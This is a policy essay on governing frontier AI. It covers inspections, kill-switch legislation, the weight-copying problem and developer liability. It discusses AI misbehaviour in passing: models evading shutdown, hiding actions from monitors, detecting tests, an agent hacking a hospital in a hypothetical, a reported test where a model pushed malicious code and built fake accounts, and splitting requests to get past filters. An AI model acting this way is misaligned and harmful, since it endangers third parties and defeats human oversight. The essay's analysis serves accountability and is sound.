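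But deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a smuggler makes a 30 per cent profit on a shipment and would have to pay twice its value if detected. Leaving prison aside, smuggling is profitable on average unless the chance of detection is above about 13 per cent. Many smugglers also work through shell companies with nothing to seize, so a larger fine would not deter them, but more inspectors probably would. Khan's network and the chip smugglers both relied on middlemen in countries with busy ports, whose governments had little reason to inspect shipments closely. The United States needs those governments' help more than it needs longer sentences.

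### Examiners and whistleblowers inside AI companies

Inspectors cannot tell from counting chips whether a company has ignored a failed safety test, so the unsigned framework that circulated in November 2026 would put federal examiners inside the companies. An examiner could read incident logs on the day staff wrote them, check who had access to the weights, and ask why a model had gained broad access to internal systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government might wait three months for a written summary of the same events.

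Few companies train frontier models, so a team of examiners at each would cost little compared with the NRC's inspectors at more than 50 sites. Finding qualified people would be harder, and one examiner could not follow thousands of changes to a company's code. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen the code and pass only suspected violations to a human, which would also protect trade secrets. But the company might find ways to fool the system, and examiners would have to confirm that the system had been given all the code.

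A cheaper option is to have several employees from different divisions regularly certify that the company is complying. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent violator. But executives would at least find it harder to blame a violation on a misunderstanding, since each signatory could be punished for lying.

Staff can also report violations that no outsider would think to look for. California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn of catastrophic danger, but does not reward them. Scher's model is the whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewarding reports of chip smuggling could pay for itself, because shipments are valuable and many people handle them. Rewards would do less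 to expose a secret government project, whose staff might fear for their families. Scher would offer asylum to informants in both cases.

### Verifying limits on research

Some researchers want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. A halt would need to limit research as well as chips, because better algorithms would gradually make limits on compute ineffective. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports such a halt, and has catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including interviews, search warrants and sting operations.

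Scher cites a study which found that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to make around half of the algorithmic advances in two leading models. Nobody can reliably find every cluster that small. Scher is more hopeful about large experiments, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail at scale, and researchers need a bigger cluster to find out which ones do.

His most useful proposal builds on this. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run, a secret team could still invent a better method, but could not use it on a monitored cluster without exposing it. To keep the method hidden, the team would need a large secret data centre too. Inspectors could also test new models for gains that the declared compute and methods did not explain. Such gains would justify an investigation but would not by themselves prove a violation, because developers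 cannot yet predict a model's abilities well and some models recognise when they are being tested.

Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for a government to watch, though doing so would invade their privacy. AI systems are taking over more of this work. Once they can do all of it, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there will be no scientists whose hiring or disappearance could alert an intelligence service. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects, but automation would leave fewer potential whistleblowers just when they were most needed. He also warns that governments could use the same monitoring powers for political repression.

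### An IAEA for AI

An international agency would have a manageable number of sites to visit. The IAEA covers more than 1,300, while there were an estimated 140 or so data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. The cost need not be prohibitive either. The IAEA had about €163 million for safeguards in 2014, roughly the price of one or two of the training runs in the earlier example (IAEA, 2015).

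The greater difficulty is that an agency that copied the IAEA's arrangements would inspect the United States and China, which lead in AI, less strictly than countries with no frontier developers. The IAEA applies full safeguards to countries that have given up nuclear weapons. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, it checks only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

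Arms control between the United States and Russia is a closer precedent, because each side opened its most sensitive sites to inspection in return for the right to inspect the other's. The New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and barred interference with spy satellites and other national means of monitoring, so neither government had to rely on inspectors alone. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026, which shows how easily such arrangements can end when relations worsen.

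The United States and China could start with a narrower arrangement than the agency OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023, by declaring their largest clusters and letting inspectors count the chips. This would build experience without exposing any code. Short-notice visits to undeclared sites would have to follow, or the system would repeat the mistake made in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors visited only declared sites. Even then, countries might never use their right to such visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever demanded one.

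### Emergency shutdown orders

The NRC can shut down a reactor before an accident happens. In March 1979 it ordered five plants to close because a faulty calculation had understated how much an earthquake would strain their pipes. American law gives no agency a comparable power designed for AI, but in June 2026 the government achieved a similar effect with export controls. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

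In July, representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. It would cover models whose training compute cost over $100 million, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

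The Department of Homeland Security could issue an order to a company after an incident such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage that nobody intended. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records as evidence, and tell affected users. Officials would then verify compliance, on site if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

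The bill has gaps that the NRC's powers do not. The department could act only after an incident, even if a test had shown that a disaster was likely. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, whereas a reactor owner must tell the NRC about an emergency within an hour.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began in such a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this problem and reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. The bill's definition requires a "controlled environment", and the department might argue that the test stopped being one once the models had reached another company's systems. But one of the models was unreleased, and the bill covers only technology that a company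 offers to others. Congress should make the bill cover any model that acts outside its test environment, released or not.

Enforcing an order to stop a model also requires a technical means of stopping it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Monitoring software sends the system the number of a suspicious job, and the system refuses that job's next request to run the model. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), attributes the delay to servers briefly storing earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the models it covers stop too. OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services.

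The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring software triggers the stop. Olivier (2026) reported in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an earlier alert at OpenAI had not led to the expected stop. A regulator should therefore use unannounced drills to test the whole sequence, from the first suspicious action to the last output, as the NRC uses emergency exercises to test reactors.

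### Why a shutdown cannot recall copied weights

A shutdown order works only on computers that the company controls. Reactor fuel stays in the building after a shutdown, but any copies of a model's weights held elsewhere keep working because they can run without a connection to the developer. The developer cannot disable these copies remotely and often cannot find out where they are.

Copying can also be fast. A connection of 100 gigabits a second, a speed common inside data centres, can move about 440 gigabytes in 35 seconds, nearly half of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. Stopping the model's output would not necessarily interrupt a transfer already under way, so developers need separate limits on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights.

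The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it probably would not cover a developer that only published weights. Officials could order known websites and cloud providers to delete a dangerous model, which would keep it from casual users but not from someone who had saved the file and had enough chips to run it.

The remaining option is to control the chips that copies run on. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss hardware that would need a renewable licence to keep working, and Scher considers chips that would run only approved models. He compares the idea to the locks that film and music companies put on digital files, which have a poor record. It would also not affect chips already in use. For now, officials who learned of a theft would have to assume that the thief could keep using the model indefinitely, and warn those most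 at risk, such as the owners of software the model could attack.

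## Choosing the liability rule for developers

Controls on AI will sometimes fail, and the people harmed will look for someone to sue. Most countries with nuclear power decided in advance that a plant's operator must pay for harm, whether or not it was careless. American law has no such rule for AI, although the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Few precedents establish whether the developer or the user pays, or how careful a developer has to be, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026).

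### What a victim has to prove

In a negligence case, the victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, broke it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. American judges often explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a better filter costs $20 million a year and would cut the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point. P × L is $50 million, more than the filter's $20 million cost, so leaving it out is negligent. But expert witnesses would have to estimate that half a percentage point without any record of past AI disasters to base it on.

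A developer cannot excuse itself simply by showing that its competitors omitted the same precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. The court held the owner liable, although few tugs carried radios.

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The victim has to show that the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the injury. In many states, proving an unsafe design means showing that the maker could reasonably have used a safer one. Bystanders as well as buyers can usually sue.

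Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claim proceed where it concerned the app's design, but not the ideas its characters expressed. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would settle the question for frontier models by declaring them products and their developers manufacturers. Another difficulty, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, is that a system may keep changing after launch, so lawyers have to establish which version was defective.

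Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of dynamite blasting and keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible pays for the harm even after taking reasonable precautions. Courts ask whether the activity creates a very significant risk even when everyone involved is careful, and whether it is uncommon. A federal appeals court put plutonium production in this category when people sued over radioactive iodine released in the 1940s from the Hanford works in Washington State.

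### When a criminal uses the model

Suppose a man with a little laboratory experience subscribes to a frontier model that the developer hosts. Over three months he asks it how to grow and spread a virus, splitting the work into innocent-looking questions to avoid triggering the safeguards. The virus kills 300 people, including him. He leaves no money, and the victims' families sue the developer.

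In a negligence suit, the developer would first deny that it had a duty to protect strangers from a customer's crime. It would then argue that the crime, not its own conduct, caused the deaths. That argument succeeded in 1998, when a federal appeals court held that the Oklahoma City bombers' crime broke the chain of causation between a maker of ammonium nitrate fertiliser and the victims.

Airlines and Boeing were less successful in seeking dismissal of claims over the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that the airlines had screened passengers carelessly and that Boeing had fitted weak cockpit doors, because hijacking was exactly the danger that screening and cockpit doors were supposed to prevent. A frontier developer is closer to the airlines than to the fertiliser company, because its published safety documents name biological attack as a risk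 and describe safeguards against it.

The families would also have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. In cases about toxic chemicals, courts often start from how much an exposure multiplies the risk. If it multiplies the risk by R, the chance that it was responsible in a given case is roughly

(R − 1) ÷ R

The trial by Hong and colleagues estimated that models from mid-2025 made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. On that estimate, the chance that a novice who succeeded did so because of the model is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29 per cent, well short of the civil standard of "more likely than not". At the top of the trial's plausible range, 2.62, the chance is 62 per cent and the families would meet that standard. Today's models are stronger, and this man was not an average novice. His chat history might be better evidence than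 any such trial, because it could show where he was stuck and which answer helped him continue.

In a product claim, the families would not have to prove that the developer's staff were careless, but they would have to point to a safer design, perhaps a filter that connected questions across many conversations. The developer could reply that such a filter would also block thousands of legitimate biologists. The Oklahoma City court judged the fertiliser from the point of view of its ordinary buyer, a farmer, and found no defect. By that test, a model that works well for students and programmers might not be defective either.

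Strict liability has weak points, although it looks like the easiest route. Courts usually consider the danger that remains when everyone takes care, and a customer who uses a model to commit murder is not taking care. A judge could therefore conclude that the danger lay in the customer's misuse and not in the model. The developer could also argue that its product is in common use, since it has hundreds of millions of users, although very few companies train such models.

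The best precedent for the families is *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves broke into an explosives storage site in Alaska and blew it up to hide the burglary. The state's supreme court still held the company strictly liable, because the risk of an explosion was what made the site hazardous. The case would apply most directly if the attacker had stolen the model's weights.

### When the model acts on its own

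Suppose a logistics company gives an AI agent the routine task of finding spare computing power. Although nobody asked it to attack anything, the agent breaks into a hospital network to use its servers. The network crashes, and patients die.

No criminal stands between the developer and the harm, but the families would struggle to prove carelessness. The developer could say that it tested the agent and never saw such behaviour, and that the logistics company gave the agent too much freedom. Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, courts should let the case go to a jury without further proof of what the developer did badly. Product law already has a similar rule for goods that fail in ways sound goods do not. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that treats AI systems as products,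 would let plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence of a defect, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

Strict liability suits an attack in which an AI agent chose the target itself much better than it suits an attack by a criminal, because the danger remains even when the people involved are careful. Criminal law suits the agent's attack badly, because the main American hacking statute requires intent, which prosecutors would struggle to show. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in Stanciuc's report that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

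Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation* notes that the law does not create strict liability. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and whether they took ordinary care, so the patients' families would still have to prove negligence.

### When someone has modified an open-weight model

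In the third version, a developer publishes its model's weights, an anonymous group retrains the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and a criminal uses the modified model to spread the virus. The group is the obvious defendant, but suing it would compensate victims only if someone can find it and it has money.

A plaintiff suing the original developer for negligence would have to argue that publishing the model was itself careless. Foreseeability would be fairly easy to show, because it is well known that users can cheaply remove a model's protections. Causation would be harder to show if people could already download a comparable model, since the attacker could have used that one.

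The product claim would probably fail. A manufacturer is normally liable only for defects that existed when the product left its hands, and the group made its changes later. A free download also may not count as a sale, and Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that product liability covers poorly. Courts have usually refused to hold gun makers strictly liable, reasoning that the danger comes from how buyers use the guns. The original developer could make the same argument about published weights.

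### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) is a July 2026 draft bill for state legislatures that would settle many of these disputes in victims' favour. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. It covers developers that used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. The compute threshold is in brackets, so each state could change it.

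The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. This makes the bill much broader than its title suggests. For a company with 500 million users, 100 deaths a year is one for every 5 million users, and bad medical advice might be enough to reach the threshold. The infrastructure category has no numerical threshold.

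All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that paid more than its share could then recover the excess from the others. These developers include the maker of a base model that someone else fine-tuned or distilled. Deployers, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users are exempt from the Act unless they are under common control with a developer, but they could still be liable under other laws. For nuclear accidents, most countries rule out such claims by channelling liability to the operator.

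A developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any version of the model for five years after release. Other developers would be liable for all the catastrophic harm their models cause, with no foreseeability test or time limit. Oddly, the bill is in this respect more lenient towards a developer that has given up control of its model. The Act would not cover the group that removed the model's refusals if that group's own training used little computing power.

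Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. A state's attorney general could seek injunctions and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit in infrastructure cases. The Act would also void contracts that force victims into arbitration or make other companies cover a developer's liability under the Act. A developer could not argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, and the Act provides no defence for having followed safety rules.

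The families of the 300 virus victims would no longer have to prove carelessness or a defect. They would still have to prove that the model "caused" the deaths, and the bill does not specify how that requirement applies when a criminal's act comes between the model and the deaths. Its sponsors should address this, because the institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), lists bioweapons as its first example of catastrophic harm.

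### Other proposals, from strict liability to immunity

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). It would also hold developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. It would therefore help the hospital patients most.

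Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy prefer a fault-based test. Their bill would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities. At a hearing the day before they introduced it, Hawley called AI agents a product whose makers should answer for reckless design, while Georgetown's Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley also wanted users to answer for reckless deployment, which would also cover the logistics company.

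Illinois considered the opposite approach in SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. These harms included death or serious injury to 100 or more people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. In return, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could instead qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI supported the bill, as Tech Newsday reported in *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

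The difference between carelessness and recklessness would decide many cases under such a shield. A developer that knew of a serious flaw and ignored it might be reckless, but one that failed to run an obvious test would probably be only negligent, in which case 300 families would get nothing. The bill missed its committee deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. The state has since enacted a law that is much like California's SB 53 and whose main duties for large developers start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

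California's vetoed SB 1047 used a negligence standard. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for later violations. For the $140 million training run in the earlier example, the maximum penalties would have been $14 million and $42 million. The bill would not have given victims a new right to sue over a breach of this duty.

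The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim shows is likely, if the case is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

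A criminal's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability once the victim has proved that a defect also contributed. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, damaged private property and lost personal data. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because models sometimes have abilities that nobody predicted.

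| Measure | When the developer pays | Effect of safety precautions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Its model causes catastrophic harm | None | Model text for states |
| CLAIM Act | Its agent harms someone | Reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | It failed to set reasonable limits on hacking | Reasonable limits avoid liability | Introduced in October 2026 |
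| Illinois SB 3444 | It acted intentionally or recklessly, or did not publish the required documents | Publishing the documents protects a merely careless developer | Stalled in May 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | It failed to take reasonable care | Evidence of care, but not conclusive | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU directive | Its defective product causes harm | Breaking safety rules can create a presumption of defect | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

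More proposals are likely. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing bills that would include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### The argument for strict liability

Victims of a careless AI developer may never be able to prove that it was careless. The company holds the training records, test results and internal arguments about safety, and a jury may not understand them. Strict liability makes most of this evidence unnecessary.

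Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would know to demand. Under negligence, a developer that has done what a reasonable company would do can stop there, because it will not pay for the accidents that remain. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, so it gains from inventing a better safeguard, or from withholding a model when no safeguard is good enough. The people at risk are mostly strangers who never agreed to the risk, and the developers are few and large.

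Even strict liability may deter too little, because a company could not pay for the largest disasters, and the most extreme might leave nobody to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He proposes that when a developer's model causes a smaller accident that courts can compensate, the developer should also pay punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same conduct risked.

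In a simplified version of his proposal, the punitive award is

D = (p × U) ÷ q

where U is the size of the uninsurable disaster, p is its probability, and q is the probability of the smaller accident. Suppose a decision to release a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The same decision carries a 1 per cent chance of a $50 million accident. If the accident happens, D is $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion, on top of the $50 million in compensation. Before release, the developer would face an expected punitive bill of 1 per cent of $10 billion, which equals the $100 million risk it was imposing on everyone else.

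The award makes sense only if preventing the small accident would also help prevent the catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer might spend heavily on avoiding visible accidents and do little about the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger and would base the award on how closely the two risks are connected. The connection is strong if an agent damages a hospital while evading human control, but weak if a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

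Courts would find p hard to estimate, since evaluators can disagree about it by a factor of hundreds, and the award would vary by the same factor. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. A $10 billion award on $50 million in compensation would be 200 times the compensation. A statute that set out the formula in advance would give developers fair warning, but the Court might still reject an award that large.

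### The argument against

Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it takes better account of benefits that the developer does not collect. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to society, the developer earns $3 billion of that, and the expected harm is $5 billion. Society gains $15 billion on balance, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $2 billion and would withdraw the model. Under negligence, a careful developer would not be liable for the harm and would keep selling the model. Medical research and software repair plausibly have large benefits of this kind. However, negligence would leave some victims to bear the harm while receiving few of the benefits, and a strictly liable developer could recover part of its liability costs by raising prices.

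Holding a company responsible for a stranger's crime also conflicts with how most people assign blame. Banks, email providers and makers of laboratory equipment might all have helped the man with the virus, and nobody proposes to make all of them strictly liable. In 2005, Congress gave gun makers broad protection from lawsuits over criminals' misuse of their guns. Unlike a gun maker, an AI developer can see what its customers ask and stop serving them, but it can do neither once it publishes its model's weights.

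When causation is uncertain, awarding either full damages or nothing can be unfair to the developer or the victims. If there is a 29 per cent chance that an attack would not have happened without the model, the ordinary rule gives victims nothing, while a lower standard of proof would make the developer pay in full for an attack that would probably have happened anyway. A court could instead award 29 per cent of the damages. American courts have occasionally divided liability by probability, mainly in cases about drugs and medical mistakes, but this is not the general rule.

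The rule would affect open release most. Few universities or small companies could accept five years of liability for everything strangers did with a model they released. The ARCH Act exempts universities and models below 10^26 FLOP, but larger American developers would still have good reason to stop publishing their best weights. As with export limits, the loss of open releases is easier to justify for a model with a new ability to cause mass harm than for one that adds little to what people can already download.

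Ramakrishnan raises the most troubling objection to liability in general. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because a memo describing a danger becomes the plaintiff's best evidence. Regulators depend heavily on developers to discover these risks. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse, and that independent experts need the power to check developers' safety work before an accident. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives, because it directly addresses the core problem that developers impose risks on others.

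The hypothetical cases suggest using different rules for different harms. Strict liability suits harm from a model's autonomous actions, since the developer shaped the model's behaviour and victims would struggle to prove a mistake. Negligence is fairer for crimes by users, provided that courts can order developers to disclose their records and presume negligence if a developer withholds or destroys them. A developer that publishes a model's weights should be liable if it did not first test the model properly with its protections removed.

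### Should a licence be a defence?

A licensed developer would understandably object if a jury punished it for releasing a model that government experts had approved. In American law, complying with safety rules is normally evidence of care, but a court can still find a company negligent because many rules set only a minimum.

Nuclear law gives operators somewhat more protection. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium, seek punitive damages under state law, although the federal government alone regulated the plant's safety. Since Congress rewrote the system in 1988, several appeals courts have held that federal radiation limits define an operator's duty to the public. Residents suing over Three Mile Island therefore had to show that the plant had released more radiation than the limits allowed.

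Regulators can measure radiation against a numerical limit, but they have no comparable standard for AI, so medical law may be a closer guide. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims about its safety, because Congress had written that protection into the statute. A year later, the Court refused to give drug makers the same protection for approved labels, partly because a company learns about new dangers after approval and can strengthen its warning.

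AI developers also learn about their models after release. Suppose a regulator's testers fail to get help with weapons from the model in the first hypothetical, and the regulator licenses it. Two months later the developer's staff discover that users can get past the filter by splitting a request into small questions. They postpone the repair until the next version, and the attack then takes place. If the licence were a complete defence, the families would recover nothing, even though the developer knew about the flaw and the regulator did not.

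A better rule would presume that a licensed developer had taken reasonable care, and let victims overcome the presumption by proving that the developer withheld information, broke a licence condition or failed to act on something it learned later. This would reward developers for being honest with the regulator, reducing the fear of disclosure that worries Ramakrishnan. Under strict liability, the licence should have no effect on compensation, because the developer is liable however careful it was, but the licence could protect an honest developer from punitive damages.

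Even this limited protection should depend on a real examination. Illinois' SB 3444 offered developers a stronger defence in exchange for publishing documents they would have written themselves. The June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan sensibly kept ordinary injury and product claims alongside its disclosure and auditing duties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

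### Developer and operator in the July 2026 incident

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had access to the live internet, and its cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, listed the UK institute with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organizations that announced serious failures to contain AI agents that summer.

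Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged thousands of computers. The institute, as the operator, chose the task and connected the model to the internet. Disconnecting it would almost certainly have prevented the attack, so a court could easily find that the institute was careless to leave it connected.

But the institute's own investigation, published in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, also contains evidence against the developer. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Clearer instructions from the operator would probably not have helped, so this evidence counts against Anthropic, which trained the model. Newer Claude models attacked less, which a plaintiff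 could present as proof that a safer design was possible. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so Anthropic could answer that they might behave worse outside a test.

The liability rule would determine how much this evidence mattered. Under negligence, a jury might assign 60 per cent of the fault to the institute and 40 per cent to Anthropic, and in some states each would pay only its share. A product liability claim would fit poorly, because Anthropic had supplied a version without its usual safeguards to an expert tester rather than selling a finished product to the public. The CLAIM draft's approach could make Anthropic pay without proof of carelessness. Under the ARCH Act, Anthropic would pay only if the damage reached the catastrophic threshold, and the institute would be exempt regardless.

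The maintainer in the actual incident would probably have had no claim against anyone. Negligence law rarely compensates lost time or money without physical injury or damage to property. Ramakrishnan would change this where a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. A campaign of fake accounts to get malicious code accepted seems to qualify.

Developers and testers could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing before each test who controls the internet connection, who monitors the model and who compensates outsiders. The agreement would divide the cost of compensation between the two organisations, but it should not limit what an outsider can claim. A developer would have good reason to keep a model's safeguards on until the tester had shown that the model could not reach anyone else's computers.

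## Making sure that victims can be paid

A court might award the families of the 300 virus victims $3 billion, but they could collect only what the developer and its insurers could pay. Nuclear law addresses this problem by making reactor owners prove, before any accident, that the money is available. AI developers have no such duty, and in 2026 many insurers were removing AI coverage from their ordinary policies.

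### How the Price-Anderson Act raises the money

For a large commercial reactor, the Act works in four steps:

1. The owner buys the most liability insurance on the market, currently $500 million per site, from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence of an owner without enough cover.
2. If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors pay equal shares of the excess, even if their own plants are running safely. Each owes up to $158.026 million per reactor for each accident.
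3. A surcharge can add 5 per cent to those shares.
4. The industry's liability ends there. Congress decides whether victims receive more, and the Act does not say where that money would come from.

The Code of Federal Regulations still gave these amounts in August 2026. The Congressional Research Service counted 95 reactors in the scheme in 2025, so the fund for one accident is:

95 × $158.026 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion

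With the surcharge, each share rises to about $165.9 million and the fund to about $16.3 billion. Adding or removing one reactor changes the total by roughly 1 per cent.

Victims might wait years to receive all of the money. Owners pay at most $24.714 million a year per reactor for each accident, so the industry would contribute about $2.3 billion a year and need more than six years to pay in full. Every year, each owner has to show the NRC that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit from a bank. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay its share and take a claim on its property.

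The Act also makes lawsuits easier to win after the worst accidents. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a severe release of radiation, the owner gives up most of its defences, including that it took proper care or that the victim was partly to blame. The victim still has to prove that radiation caused the harm. Ordinary property insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so a family with a contaminated house would depend on this fund.

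### Whom victims can sue

Suppose a faulty valve made by an outside manufacturer causes a reactor accident. In the United States, victims can sue the manufacturer as well as the reactor's owner, but the owner's insurance and the industry's payments cover both. Lawyers call this economic channelling, because the same fund pays the victims whichever company loses in court. Under the Paris and Vienna Conventions, which use legal channelling, a court would dismiss the claim against the manufacturer and hold the operator strictly liable.

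Either way, suppliers don't need separate insurance for the same accident, so insurers can offer the operator more cover. Legal channelling also spares victims from working out whom to sue. But it gives the valve maker less reason to be careful, unless its contract with the operator makes it repay some of the cost.

The treaty system guarantees at least €1.5 billion, about a tenth of the American fund. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from the member states together. The United States has joined a newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which lets it keep economic channelling and adds an international layer of compensation. Congress decided that American nuclear suppliers would pay the country's contribution.

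### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Three Mile Island led to more claims under the Act than any other accident. The plant's own insurance covered the payments, which came to about $71 million according to the Congressional Research Service. Insurers paid evacuated families' living costs within days, before any court had considered who was at fault. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver of defences did not apply when residents sued later.

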